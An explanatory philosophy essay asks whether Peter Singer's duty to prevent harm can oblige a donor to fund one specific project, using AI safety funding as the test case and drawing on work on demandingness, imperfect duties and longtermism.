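# When a general duty to prevent harm requires funding a specific cause, with AI safety as the test case

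## What is the argument that we must pay to prevent harm?

Under the general duty to prevent harm, a person ought to prevent something very bad when doing so requires a small enough sacrifice. Most people accept this duty when a child is drowning within reach. Philosophers have used it to argue that people in rich countries do wrong when they keep money that could save lives elsewhere, and similar reasoning now supports appeals for work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Such an appeal must get from the general duty to a specific duty, which makes it wrong not to do one named act, such as giving a stated sum to a stated project. AI is a hard test for that step because the possible harm is enormous but the effect of a single payment is very difficult to estimate.

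### Singer's principle

The best-known version of the argument comes from Peter Singer, an Australian moral philosopher, who wrote *Famine, Affluence and Morality* in November 1971 and published it the next year. By then, poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal into refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and donors had given about £65 million in total.

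Singer began by assuming that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad. He then added the strong principle, that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing "anything of comparable moral importance", we ought to do it. Such a sacrifice could be causing something else comparably bad, doing something wrong in itself, or failing to promote a comparable good. He wrote that a weaker, moderate principle was enough for the case of the refugees. It requires us to act only when we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything "morally significant".

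If saving a stranger's life meant losing two fingers, the strong principle would require the rescue because two fingers are not comparable to a life, but the moderate principle would not because the loss is still significant. The strong principle could also require a donor to keep giving money until the next gift caused as much suffering at home as it relieved in Bengal. The moderate principle requires much less, though critics still find it too demanding, and Singer expected that acting on it would change our lives fundamentally.

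His illustration is a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by ought to wade in and save the child, because muddy clothes are insignificant next to a death. Hardly anyone would disagree, but the principle behind the example applies just as strongly when the person in danger is far away or when many other people could help.

Singer wrote that it makes no moral difference whether the person he can help is a neighbour's child ten yards away or a Bengali ten thousand miles away. He granted that we may be better at judging what somebody nearby needs, and that this would be a reason to help neighbours first. But he replied that expert observers on the spot could direct aid to Bengal almost as effectively as a donor could help someone on the same block. This part of the argument therefore depends on there being people who know what works. Famine relief had such people in 1971, and their estimate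 comes to about £52 to keep one refugee alive for a year.

Singer also thought that the presence of other people around the pond who could help does not reduce anyone's duty to help. He considered the argument that if everyone in my position gave £5, there would be enough for the refugees, and I have no reason to give more than others like me, so I need give only £5. He replied that the premise is hypothetical but the conclusion is not. In fact, not everyone will give £5, so a larger gift will prevent more suffering. He did allow that what other people actually give matters. Those who give late, knowing how much money is still missing, need not give more than that amount.

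### Duty and charity

Singer concluded that we ought to give money to famine relief instead of spending it on a new coat, and that it is wrong not to. On the ordinary view, the gift is generous, but buying the coat is not wrong. Philosophers call an act supererogatory, or beyond duty, if it is good to do but not wrong to leave undone, and Singer denied that giving to famine relief is such an act.

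In this argument, saying that you ought to do something means that not doing it would be wrong. In everyday speech, "ought" can mean only that something would be a good idea. An act is permissible when it is not wrong. Many moral theories add that people have moral options, which are permissions to do less good than they could, usually because doing more would require too great a sacrifice. The ordinary view is that the coat buyer is using a moral option, but Singer holds that no such option exists when the sacrifice is this small.

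Two failures to help can also be equally wrong without being equally blameworthy. *Peter Singer's 'Famine, Affluence, and Morality'*, an online study guide to the essay, suggests that watching a child drown reveals a worse character than failing to donate does, because distant suffering is so much easier to ignore. On this view, the two failures are still equally serious moral mistakes. The guide also notes that someone can accept every premise of the argument while rejecting utilitarianism, Singer's own theory, on which the right act is the one that does the most good overall.

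The essay helped inspire effective altruism (EA), a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. It also led the philosophers Toby Ord and Will MacAskill to found Giving What We Can, through which more than 11,000 people have pledged a tenth of their income.

### The argument applied to AI safety

An AI safety project is research, policy work or training meant to lower the chance that AI systems cause serious harm. Jacob Tsimerman announced on winning a Fields Medal in 2026 that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. In early September he said he was setting up one such project, the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. The mathematician Timothy Gowers agreed to join its scientific advisory panel. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) says he is less worried than Tsimerman but does not know how worried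 he ought to be. He argues that if mathematicians can reduce the probability that AI wipes out humanity by 0.1%, that is surely worth doing, since "the expected number of lives saved is over eight million".

This is a calculation of expected value, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. There are a little over eight billion people, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving everyone has an expected value of about eight million lives. That figure is an average over two very different outcomes, since the institute would almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives but has a small chance of saving everyone.

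The calculation concerns a whole field's effort, but a donor needs to know the marginal effect, which is the difference one extra payment makes given what everyone else does. In an invented example, a $10 million project lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and its effect is proportional to its budget. A $1,000 gift then lowers the chance by one in ten million, which saves about 800 lives in expectation. The study guide puts the cost of saving one child through the best global health charities at a few thousand dollars. On these figures, AI safety saves far more lives per dollar, but only because of the assumed 0.1-point reduction, which nobody has measured.

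"Worth doing" is also a weaker verdict than "wrong not to do". To reach the stronger one, a fundraiser can borrow Singer's premises, much as the study guide sets them out for famine relief:

1. An AI catastrophe would be very bad.
2. This payment to this AI safety project would help prevent one.
3. The payment would cost the donor nothing morally significant.
4. If a person can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, that person ought to do it.
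5. So the donor ought to make this payment.

The argument has a gap. The principle in line 4 is about preventing something, while line 2 is only about *helping* to prevent it, which may mean a minute change in probability. Beckstead, Singer and Wage suggested a possible repair in a 2013 article on human extinction. They wrote that when there is some risk of a truly catastrophic outcome and we can reduce it "at an acceptable cost", we should do so, and that we can measure how bad a risk is by multiplying its probability by the badness of the outcome. Replacing line 4 with this principle closes the gap, but the new principle is more controversial than the one about the pond, because a passer-by who wades in expects to save a child, while someone who pays to cut a risk by one in ten million will very probably change nothing.

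The first premise is the safest, though Singer has complicated it. In *Doing the Most Good* (2015), he wrote that if another form of conscious intelligent life replaced our species, this would not in itself be catastrophic from an impartial view. He added that even the killing of all existing humans would be a very small part of the loss that some philosophers see in extinction, since they count all the generations that would never live. This only slightly weakens the argument, because the moderate principle requires only a very bad outcome, and eight billion deaths are very bad by anyone's standard. Views about future people affect the *size* of the expected value. In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), de Lazari-Radek and Singer observe that even someone who gives a merely possible life a tenth of the weight of a present one will often find reducing extinction risk highly cost-effective.

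There is more doubt about the payment itself. The project may fail, or it may be good but have no use for another $1,000. Another donor may be willing to fill the same gap, in which case the gift mostly frees that donor's money for something else. The donor may also be unable to tell which of these is true. According to the study guide, someone who cannot be sure whether the child in the pond is drowning or playing may still have to wade in, provided the chance of helping is high enough to justify the sacrifice. That seems right, but it assumes that the person can roughly judge the chance, which a donor considering a new research institute may be unable to do.

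The cost of a single donation can also be misleading. A thousand dollars may mean little to a well-paid professional, but the same reasoning will apply when the appeal comes again next month. The study guide compares this to an endless line of ponds, each with a child in it, and concludes that we should look at the whole pattern of giving when we ask whether a sacrifice is significant.

Finally, the pond example has only one child and one thing to do. A donor with $1,000 could buy malaria nets, pay for asteroid tracking, or support any of a number of AI safety projects. A fundraiser for each could make the same five-line argument, but the donor can spend the money only once. According to Gowers, even the institute's founder, Tsimerman, readily admits that something like an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety, especially in the short term, than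 better mathematical foundations. Beckstead, Singer and Wage also thought that worthwhile projects to prevent extinction probably exist, but conceded that identifying specific ones was still a substantial challenge.

### Singer's doubts about AI

Singer has accepted much of this reasoning but still hesitated over AI. In their book, he and de Lazari-Radek argue for reducing extinction risk "as long as we have some understanding of what will reduce that risk". *The Most Good You Can Do* (also titled *Doing the Most Good*) lists hostile superintelligent AI among the ways humanity might end. In it, Singer favours strategies that also bring immediate benefits, such as eating fewer animal products, which would spare animals and make a pandemic less likely.

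Singer was blunter in interviews. The Oxford Political Review collected his remarks in August 2019 in *Is AI Safety 'Rather Speculative Long-Termism'?*, a reply to him. He said it is hard to know how likely an AI takeover is or how we could prevent one with our present knowledge, and concluded that we did not know enough to divert any funds from existing charities. He also said that a 1% risk of extinction would definitely be worth acting on.

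The reply first addresses the 1% threshold, citing a survey in which AI researchers gave an 18% probability to an "existential catastrophe" from advanced AI. Singer had warned that such surveys have low response rates and that AI researchers gain from making their field sound momentous. The reply argues that the figure stays above his threshold even after a generous correction for bias. That is a fair objection to someone who named 1%. But the threshold concerns the size of the danger, and a donor also needs to know how much of it a payment would remove.

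On prevention, the article contends that Singer has the order backwards, because not knowing how to prevent a catastrophe is a reason to pay for research that could find out. This is the stronger part of the reply, and it shows that ignorance doesn't always excuse doing nothing. But the reply also needs some reason to think that research at this stage would find an answer. The article offers two examples of progress, but one of them, generative adversarial networks, is a technique for producing realistic images and other synthetic data, which makes it an odd example of progress in safety. The reply also supports research in general, so a donor could agree with all of it and still not know which laboratory to fund.

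Singer's position had softened a little by December, in *Peter Singer on being provocative, EA, how his moral views have changed* (2019), a podcast episode by Robert Wiblin, Arden Koehler and Keiran Harris. He accepted that the long-term future matters enormously. He said we know what would reduce the risk from asteroids, but it is "hard to be confident" that anything done now will reduce the risk from superintelligent AI. Some researchers had told him that such systems were perhaps 50 years away, and that we would know more in 20 or 30. Wiblin answered that forecasts ranged from ten years to a hundred, so some people should start work now as a kind of insurance. Singer did not object, and called it "a relatively modest kind of investment". His remaining worry was largely strategic. He thought fewer people would join effective altruism if it became known mainly for its concern with extinction.

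Singer has not dismissed the subject since. In his endorsement on 80,000 Hours' page for *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book about threats to humanity's survival, he calls them "perhaps the most important" problem we will ever face. But in *The Hinge of History* (2021), he again urged that steps against extinction should also benefit people living now and in the near future, and named escape from poverty and education as good candidates. His more recent appearances on AI have had other themes. Daniel Faggella's *Optimizing the Future for Joy, and the Exploration of the Good*, a June 2025 interview, is part of a series on what would make a worthy successor to humanity. In Metacast's *Peter Singer* (October 2025), he discussed how we ought to treat AI systems if they become conscious.

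His thought that we could wait 20 or 30 years looks much weaker now that the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), puts the chance that we all die from smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. A high estimate of the risk does less to answer his doubt about means. If a project removes a thousandth of the risk, it would save about 80,000 lives in expectation at Singer's threshold of 1%, and about four million at Irving's 50%, but both figures assume that the project does reduce the risk by that much.

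## Does a general duty ever require one particular act?

A general duty requires a particular act when no other act would fulfil it. Philosophers discuss how an "ought" is transmitted from an end to the means of achieving it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) sets out two simple rules for this. The rule for necessary means requires someone who ought to achieve an end to do anything the end can't be achieved without. The rule for sufficient means requires that person to do anything that would achieve the end, even if something else would achieve it just as well.

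An act is not required just because it would be enough to fulfill a duty. Suppose a woman ought to take a job in Alaska. She could fly there, but the fare is more than she would earn, and a merchant ship offers her free passage. She ought not to fly, even though flying would get her there.

Combining the two rules gives worse results. The encyclopedia shows this with an argument from Ryan Millsap, adapted here to a donor. Suppose she ought to fund project A. If she funds A, she does at least one of two things, funding A or buying a coat, so she ought to do at least one of them. Buying a coat is sufficient for that, so she ought to buy a coat. By the same steps, she would be required to do anything at all.

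The pond case fits the rule for necessary means. The child will die unless the passer-by rescues him, so the general duty to prevent harm requires that rescue, though the passer-by can still choose which bank to wade in from and whether to take off his shoes. But for a donor with thousands of possible gifts, funding any one project is normally neither necessary nor sufficient.

Some philosophers doubt even the rule for necessary means. In an example by Jackson and Pargetter, Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book, which he can do only if he accepts the commission. But if he accepts, he will probably never write the review, so perhaps he ought not to accept. A donor could be in the same position with a project that needs three yearly payments and achieves nothing if the money stops after one. Benjamin Kiesewetter has defended the rule, arguing partly that it must be possible for a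 person to fulfil all their duties together. If Procrastinate ought to write the review and also ought to decline it, he cannot do everything he ought to do. *Transmission Failures* (2017) replies that this defence relies on principles we should not accept without qualification. The dispute matters only to donors who expect to give up halfway. They cannot safely conclude that they ought to make the first payment just because the project needs it.

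### One thousand dollars and three projects

Suppose a donor has $1,000 that she would otherwise spend on a coat. Three projects each need exactly $1,000, she can fund only one, and nobody else will pay. Everyone knows that Project A would save ten lives, B would also save ten, and C would save one.

Singer's principle applies to each bad thing we could prevent. If the donor weighs each project only against the coat, she ought to fund A, she ought to fund B, and she ought to fund C, but she cannot fund all three.

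Singer's own account of sacrifice removes the conflict, but it also seems to remove the duty to give. He counts failing to promote a comparable good as a sacrifice, so the donor has to include the good that her money would have done in its best other use. If she funds A, she fails to save the ten people whom B would have saved. Ten lives are comparable to ten lives, so the strong principle, taken literally, does not require her to fund A. For the same reason, it does not require her to fund B. Funding C would forgo even more, so she does not have to fund C either. She can apparently buy the coat instead.

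If B would save 1,000 lives instead, the strong principle does require funding B, because the ten lives that A would save are not comparable to 1,000. If B would save twelve lives, most people would call that comparable to A's ten, and the principle again requires nothing.

The moderate principle does even worse on this reading, because *any* morally significant sacrifice cancels the duty. The donor would not have to fund B even if it saved 1,000 people, because the one person C could have saved would die, and one life is significant however many others are at stake. Akova argues in the doctoral thesis *Effective Altruism and Extreme Poverty* (2020) that the principle then "demands nothing of us at all" and that this reading is self-defeating.

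Singer clearly did not mean that having two good causes removes the duty to fund either. The mistake is to compare A with B when the question is whether to fund either of them. We can repair the argument by applying the strong principle to a broader act, *funding A or B*. A donor who funds A or B gives up the coat, or at most the one life that C would save, and neither is comparable to ten lives. So she ought to fund A or B, but it does not follow that she ought to fund A in particular, or B in particular.

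We reason this way all the time. Kiesewetter and Gertken, in *How Do Reasons Transmit to Non-Necessary Means?*, use the example of Buridan's ass, which starved between two equally attractive piles of hay because it had no decisive reason to choose either. They point out that it did have a decisive reason to eat *a* pile of hay, and eating either one would have been a way of doing so. Joseph Raz's similar principle, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that when we have an undefeated reason to do something, we have reason to carry out "any one (but only one)" of the plans that would help us do it.

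| Lives saved by A, B and C | Strong principle, taken literally | Strong principle, repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 and 1 | No project required | Fund A or B |
| 10, 12 and 1 | No project required, if 10 and 12 are comparable | Fund A or B |
| 10, 1,000 and 1 | Fund B | Fund B |

The repaired duty has sensible results in the simple cases. Buying the coat is wrong. Sending $500 to each of A and B is also wrong, because neither could save anyone with half the amount it needs. Funding C is wrong too, because the donor could have saved ten people with the same money.

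The moderate principle does not give this last answer, even with the repair. If the donor funds A or B, she gives up the life that C would save, which is morally significant. The moderate principle can therefore require her only to fund A, B *or* C, and leaves her free to choose C. Akova makes the same complaint using a case in which I could prevent something very bad by giving up either my home or £5. The moderate principle does not require me to give up the £5 rather than my home. Akova concludes that Singer's moderate argument leads to altruism but not to *effective* altruism, which needs a separate principle about choosing the most effective option. This is awkward for fundraisers, because the principle that nearly everybody can accept shows only that a well-off person ought to do something, not that she ought to choose the most effective option.

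The strong principle also runs into trouble when there are thousands of possible gifts. Suppose there are ten projects instead of three, and they would save ten lives, nine, eight and so on down to one. The duty cannot be to fund one of the best three, because the third would save eight lives and the fourth seven, and those are surely comparable. The fourth project therefore has to join the list. The same reasoning then adds the fifth and sixth, and may not stop until the list includes projects far worse than the best one. The repair works with A, B and C only because the gap between ten lives and one is so wide.

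We can stop the slide by ruling out any project that is far worse than the best one available and costs the donor no less. This seems reasonable, but it is a further principle about choosing between gifts and needs its own defense.

With that addition, a general duty can still require funding a single project if every other project is far worse, has closed, or already has all the money it can use. But to show this, the fundraiser for A has to know a good deal about B and C. It is not enough to show that A is excellent and that the donor can easily afford to fund it, because both could be equally true of B.

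### Singer on population control

Singer addressed a version of this problem in his original essay. Many people in the early 1970s thought that famine relief only postponed starvation, because the refugees saved in Bengal would have children who would go hungry a few years later. Singer thought there was very good evidence for this worry, and he agreed that the earth could not support indefinite population growth at the current rate. But he denied that this excused anyone from acting. If relief only postponed starvation, he argued, then "the best means of preventing famine, in the long run, is population control", and people ought to support organisations working on that instead of more orthodox relief.

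Singer kept the general duty fixed but made the specific duty depend on the facts. A person who accepted the population forecast would have no duty to pay for famine relief, but an equally strong duty to pay for something else. He made one exception, for people who thought every method of population control was intrinsically wrong or would do serious harm.

In a postscript to the revised edition of *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer wrote that we have no obligation to give aid unless it is likely to be effective in reducing starvation or malnutrition. He used "obligation" to mean simply what we ought to do, so this limits his conclusion. He also thought there was a serious case for refusing aid to countries that took no steps to slow their population growth, and for helping those prepared to take "strong measures". He called this a horrible choice, but he did not think making aid conditional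 coerced a sovereign nation, since nobody forces a country to accept aid.

Besides discussing cutting people off from aid, Singer's postscript says that aid should give poor people more economic security, particularly in old age, so that they would not need large families to look after them. This would reduce hunger directly and slow population growth. He added that his argument had never been only about handing out food. He thought agricultural development was usually a better long-term investment, and that aid "should be of whatever type is most effective".

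The forecast turned out to be wrong. World population has more than doubled since 1971, but its growth rate peaked in the late 1960s and has since fallen by about half, while food production has grown faster than population. East Bengal, now Bangladesh, had a terrible famine in 1974 but has had nothing comparable since, even though its population has also more than doubled. Women there had nearly seven children each on average in the early 1970s and now have a little over two, mostly because of voluntary family planning, better child survival and girls' schooling. No planet can support endless growth at the 1971 rate, but it did not follow that relief merely postpones starvation.

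Strong measures did enormous harm. During the state of emergency that Indira Gandhi's government declared in India in 1975, officials sterilised around eight million people in one year, using quotas, threats to people's pay and housing, and sometimes outright force. China limited most urban couples to one child from about 1980 until 2015, and local officials enforced the limit with heavy fines and, in many cases, forced abortions and sterilisations. Singer's reply about sovereign nations does not address this harm, because these governments coerced their own citizens. His earlier exception does, because forced sterilisation is wrong in itself and has very bad consequences, while offering contraceptives or old-age pensions need not be wrong or have such consequences. Population control could be pursued by several means, so a duty to support the best of them would not have required supporting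 the harshest.

A reader of Singer in 1972 could therefore have accepted his principle, trusted the forecast, and moved her money from hungry refugees to a population programme. She would have followed his reasoning correctly and probably done less good. Singer wrote that we didn't need a really expert assessment of the facts before acting on famine, because nobody disputed that people were suffering or that we could do something about it, through relief, population control or both. That was enough to establish a duty to do something, but expert assessment mattered a great deal in deciding whether to fund relief or population control.

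The same switch can happen with AI safety. Suppose a donor agrees with Tsimerman that a treaty to slow AI development would probably do more good than his institute's mathematics. If $1,000 would achieve about the same fraction of either goal, then by Singer's reasoning she ought to fund the treaty campaign. If her money can do nothing for a treaty, the treaty's greater value gives her no reason to withhold the gift from the institute. She has to compare what her money would do for each goal, as well as how important the goals are.

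### Aid as an imperfect duty

Singer treats every opportunity to help as a possible duty and then looks for something that cancels it. Followers of Immanuel Kant usually regard helping others as an imperfect duty, which requires us to adopt an aim but leaves us some choice about when, how and for whom to act on it. *Kant on Imperfect Duties* recounts Kant's example of a man who considers never helping anybody. Kant argued that the man could not rationally want everyone to follow this policy, because he would sometimes need help himself. This argument rules out never helping, but it does not identify any particular person he must help.

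On this view, a donor clearly need not fund project A, but it is hard to explain why she must still rescue a drowning child. If helping is always a matter of choice, perhaps she can walk past the child and help somebody else another day.

Violetta Igneski's dissertation *Rescue and the Duty to Aid* (2001) argues that there are two separate duties. The duty to rescue is perfect: it requires a particular act, and doing that act discharges it completely. The duty to help needy people is imperfect, so we can do our share of it but never finish. The duties differ in what they require, and Igneski does not claim that rescue is more pressing. A passer-by at the pond and someone who could donate may both do wrong by doing nothing, but only the passer-by is required to perform a specific act.

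Barbara Herman divides duties to help according to what the other person needs. Stohr (2011), in *Kantian Beneficence and the Problem of Obligatory Aid*, discusses Herman's proposal using the example of a flat tyre. Changing a stranger's tyre is normally a kindness that we may decline. But if the driver is on the way to hospital, the flat tyre keeps them from meeting a true need, which is something a person must have to go on living and acting as a rational being. We are then strictly required to help unless our own true needs are at risk, even if we helped someone else yesterday.

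Stohr objects that this requires too much in some cases and too little in others. Imagine a rich surgeon who spends two weeks operating on poor people abroad. Thousands more have a true need of her skills, so Herman's rule seems to forbid her ever to go home. Now imagine a man in a lift who will not hold the door for a group of elderly people. They could take the next lift and have no true need of his help, but it would still be wrong for him not to press the button. (Herman has since set out, in *Challenges of Beneficence*, an account with three duties of assistance that focuses on people's ends instead of their needs.)

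The first half of this objection matters most for charitable giving. Malaria and AI catastrophe both threaten true needs, so Herman's rule would require donors to make every useful donation until their own true needs were in danger. An imperfect duty was supposed to be less demanding than that.

Stohr's own solution is to divide a single duty into two parts. We may choose when to help, but we must never be indifferent to other people, which would mean giving their aims no weight at all in our plans. There are usually many ways to avoid indifference. If a friend wants a concert ticket, a person can wish her luck or lend her an umbrella without standing in the rain to buy the ticket for her. But a driver who passes an unconscious man on a lonely road to keep a dinner reservation can't claim to care about him. Stopping is required in that case because it is the only way not to be indifferent.

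This is the rule for necessary means again, except that the act is necessary for having an attitude rather than for achieving an outcome. It also gives a plausible answer about the surgeon. She may go home after two weeks, because she has responded to a need that no one could expect her to meet alone. But if one last patient is in the waiting room, Stohr thinks she should operate on him if she possibly can. He has come to her and asked for help, and telling him that she has already helped many people like him would not be an adequate reply.

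A fundraiser's request does not necessarily put the donor in the surgeon's position. In a closer example from Stohr, a passer-by politely refuses a homeless man's request for change but gives generously to a local programme that offers food, shelter and medical care to homeless people, including him. Stohr thinks this is enough, because the refusal does not show indifference to the man. By the same reasoning, a donor who turns down one AI safety project but supports another that protects the same people has not treated anyone as unimportant. A donor who turned down every such appeal and had never thought about the danger would be harder to defend.

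Noggle (2009), in *Give Till It Hurts?*, explains the duty to save a child drowning in a pond without a separate duty about attitudes. He thinks other people's welfare should be one of the central projects of our lives, alongside our families and our own deepest interests. Someone committed to a project can pass up some opportunities to advance it, just as a serious philosopher doesn't read every philosophy article, but some opportunities are so good that refusing them would show the person wasn't committed after all. Noggle imagines a mountaineer who has climbed three of the six great peaks he wants to climb. He sees a lost necklace in a shallow pond, and the reward for it would more than pay for his next expedition. If he won't wade in to get it, we should doubt that he still wants to climb. Similarly, someone who has already given a great deal to charity but won't wade in to save a drowning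 child can hardly claim to care about other people's welfare.

On Noggle's view, an agent has a specific duty to help when the need is grave, the sacrifice is trivial and no one else can help. *Kant's Moral Theory and Demandingness* (2015) gives a similar account of rescue, in which "latitude shrinks away" in certain circumstances. An appeal for $1,000 rarely meets these conditions. The sacrifice may be small, but the donor is seldom the only person who could pay, and she has other ways to act on the same concern.

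Critics think this leaves far too much to the donor's taste. Stohr quotes an objection from Brad Hooker about two strangers who both need help, one of whom has greater needs and would benefit much more. If helping is an imperfect duty, it seems I can pick either one, but Hooker thinks that, other things being equal, I should help the needier. In Akova's even starker case, three researchers have each invented a malaria vaccine and must choose one to distribute. One vaccine protects people for a year, another for five years, and the third for ten, but they are otherwise the same. It would be absurd to distribute the one-year vaccine on the grounds that we are free to choose how we help.

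A Kantian can accept much of this. The freedom to decide whether to help today doesn't include the freedom to help badly for no reason. Noggle finds it hard to see how anyone could adopt human welfare as an aim without giving significant priority to people who face the greatest threats, and expects beneficent people to favour organisations that do the most good with their money. If our donor always chose projects like C when she could have funded A for the same price, we would start to wonder whether human welfare was really her aim.

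But Noggle judges a pattern of behaviour over a lifetime, so a single gift to C would not prove that the donor lacked the right aim. Hooker objects that the single choice is already wrong. His view is more convincing when the donor has no particular attachment to either project. Kantians give us latitude so that we can live our own lives and pursue the things we care about, and a careless choice of C does not serve that purpose. That is harder to say if C funds research into the disease that killed the donor's sister. Noggle's account lets her act on that attachment, at least sometimes. Hooker could reply that funding A would have saved nine more people, who also had families.

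## How much cost cancels the duty?

The general duty to prevent harm applies only when the cost is low enough. A $50 gift costs a well-paid professional very little, but a thousand such gifts cost $50,000, and the argument for the thousandth is the same as the argument for the first. Whether the duty requires the next gift can therefore depend on whether we count the cost of that gift alone or of all the gifts together.

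What counts as a cost is also unclear. If cost is measured in money, giving $50 is the same sacrifice for a cleaner as for a surgeon, which can't be right. Measuring it by unhappiness has a different problem, which *Effective altruism, tithing, and a principle of progressive giving* (Aloyo 2023) illustrates with two examples from Barry and Lawford-Smith. A miser is distraught after giving away a little money, while a doctor who treats poor patients in harsh conditions is living her dream. If only feelings count, the miser has sacrificed more. Barry and Lawford-Smith prefer to ask how a loss would affect a reasonable person, so that people can't reduce their duties by resenting them.

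### Counting one gift or all of them

In *The Moral Demands of Affluence* (2004), the philosopher Garrett Cullity distinguished two ways of adding up the cost to a donor. On the iterative reading, we consider only the cost of each further gift, while on the aggregate reading we also count her past sacrifices.

Suppose a donor earns $100,000 and has made 400 gifts of $50 this year, or $20,000 in all. On the iterative reading, she ought to make another, because $50 still costs her little and would help as much as the first $50 did. The same is true of each further gift until she is so poor that losing $50 would be a serious blow. On the aggregate reading, the next gift would bring her total sacrifice to $20,050, and she may be entitled to stop.

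Adding up the cost of a donor's gifts doesn't by itself limit her duty to give, because the benefits add up as well. Aloyo cites the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimate that $4,500 given to the most effective public health charity saves about one life. At that price, $50,000 saves about eleven people. Losing $50,000 is not comparable to eleven deaths, so Singer's strong principle still requires the gifts. The moderate principle does not, because losing $50,000 is morally significant. Anyone who wants to limit the strong principle has to explain why a sacrifice can be too great to require even when it is small compared with the good it does.

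Cullity's explanation, as Murphy (2007) summarises it, starts from what makes a life worth saving. We save people partly so that they can have friendships and projects of their own. If it were wrong for the rescuer to pursue these things, Cullity argues, other people's interest in them could not give her a reason to save anybody. A duty that left her no life of her own would therefore undermine its own justification.

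This argument is ingenious, but a child who survives malaria may never have money to spare. Even on Singer's view, she would then do nothing wrong by enjoying her friendships, so the donor has a good reason to save her, whatever the donor is allowed to enjoy. Even if the argument succeeds, Cullity defends only some personal spending. The abstract of his chapter *Requirement* (2004) describes the resulting view as "not puritanical, but ... still demanding".

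Timmerman (2015), in *Sometimes there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown*, argues from an example. Unlucky Lisa's bank calls to say that hackers are taking $200 from her account every five minutes and will continue until she comes in person to stop them. The bank is across the street, but on the way she passes hundreds of shallow ponds, each with a small child drowning in it. She needs about five minutes to save each child, and once she enters the bank, all the others will drown. In an hour she could save twelve children but would lose $2,400. The same thing happens every day for the rest of her life.

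Singer's principle requires Lisa to keep rescuing children until she has given up her house, her car and her books, and she could never rebuild her life because the hackers would be back the next day. Timmerman thinks she may go into the bank early at least once in her remaining 80 years, so that she can afford an evening at the theatre. If she may do this even once, Singer's principle is false, because it never allows it. Timmerman suggests that we readily agree with Singer about the pond because we imagine the rescue happening only once. Singer could reply that our intuitions about Lisa are unreliable, but then he could not rely on our intuitions about the pond either.

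The example is a good objection to the strong principle, but someone who holds the moderate principle can agree with Timmerman about the theatre, as long as they count all of Lisa's losses together. The example also leaves most of the demand in place. Timmerman is inclined to think that Lisa must rescue "a great many children", and he says the rest of us should give as much as she should, though he gives no figure.

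The child who drowns because Lisa went to the theatre was in as much danger as the first one she saved, and it would be strange to say that his life mattered less because he was the thousandth. *Frequent Rescues* (Pummer, 2023) avoids saying this by separating requiring reasons, which tend to make an act a duty, from permitting reasons, which only tend to make it permissible not to do it. The thousandth child gives Lisa a requiring reason as strong as the first child did, but her permitting reasons have grown because they reflect the costs over her whole lifetime. According to Muñoz's review of *The Rules of Rescue*, the book containing Pummer's chapter, these costs include the strain of always being on the alert for people to help. Lisa must therefore take some of her opportunities to rescue people, but not all of them.

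Simply adding up a person's past sacrifices would excuse too much. Suppose a woman who has given away half her income for thirty years passes a drowning child. Almost nobody would excuse her for walking on, although ruining her clothes may cost more than a $50 donation she could refuse without doing wrong. One plausible difference is how often she can expect to be asked. She will hardly ever come across another drowning child, so rescuing every one she meets would cost her little, but agreeing to every appeal for $50 would cost her a fortune. Appeals for AI safety are much more like the $50 appeals.

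Richard Miller, in *Beneficence, Duty and Distance* (2004), limits how much a person must care about people in need, rather than judging each gift separately. His principle of sympathy requires her to care only up to the point where caring any more would put her at significant risk of a worse life, once she has met her other responsibilities. This demands less than Singer's moderate principle, because it allows purchases that are not morally significant in themselves but are part of a pursuit she values, such as a musician's concert tickets. Miller applies a separate principle, about rescuing people nearby, to the drowning child.

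Miller gives no amount, but *Giving isn't demanding* (MacAskill, Mogensen and Ord 2018) does. Under its "very weak principle of sacrifice", most middle-class people in rich countries ought to use at least 10% of their income to improve other people's lives effectively. It defines "middle-class" as the top half of earners, except people with unusually high living costs. Somebody earning $100,000 would owe at least $10,000 a year, the equivalent of two hundred $50 gifts.

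They argue that giving away 10% of income lowers happiness much less than people expect. Extra money does less for people who already have plenty, and their comparison of people on different incomes suggests that earning 10% less lowers the average American's happiness by only about 0.1 points on a ten-point scale. They add that giving may make people happier. The World Happiness Report's *Doing Good and Feeling Good* also reports that altruism and well-being are often positively correlated, though this may be partly because happy people give more.

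Aloyo thinks even 10% is too much for some of the people the principle covers. He imagines a school secretary in New York who takes home $40,000 a year, or $3,333 a month. The median rent for a one-bedroom flat was about $2,700 a month, and care for a baby averaged $1,250. Together they exceed the secretary's take-home pay by about $600, before food. The secretary could share a flat, but finding another $333 a month for charity would hardly be a *very weak* sacrifice. Aloyo also points out that giving up money you already have can feel worse than never having had it, which a comparison of richer and poorer people doesn't show. He would ask for a higher percentage from people with more income and wealth. These are good objections to a flat rate, but they do little to excuse well-paid professionals from the duty.

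### Do higher stakes justify higher costs?

MacAskill and colleagues' second defence is that the sacrifice we can reasonably be required to make depends on how much is at stake. This is plausible up to a point. Few people think you must lose both legs to save one stranger, but many would be less sure if it would save a whole city. Human extinction would be worse still, so perhaps a donor must give far more to prevent it than for anything else.

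Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, build an argument on this idea. Longtermism is roughly the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and the strong version makes effects on the far future the most important consideration in our most important decisions. Greaves and MacAskill also have a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025). Their argument for a duty runs roughly as follows:

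1. If a decision could do an enormous amount of good or harm, no serious side-constraint applies, and any personal prerogatives are "comparatively minor", then one ought to choose a near-best option.
2. The most important decisions that people face today meet all three conditions.
3. In those decisions, an option is near-best overall only if it is near-best for the far future.
4. So in those decisions, one ought to choose an option that is near-best for the far future.

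A side-constraint is a rule against acts such as killing an innocent person, even for a good result. A prerogative is a moral option. The third premise depends on the enormous number of people who may live in the future. The second premise is narrower than it looks, because the conclusion covers only decisions that meet the conditions, as Wilkinson points out in *How to neglect the long term*.

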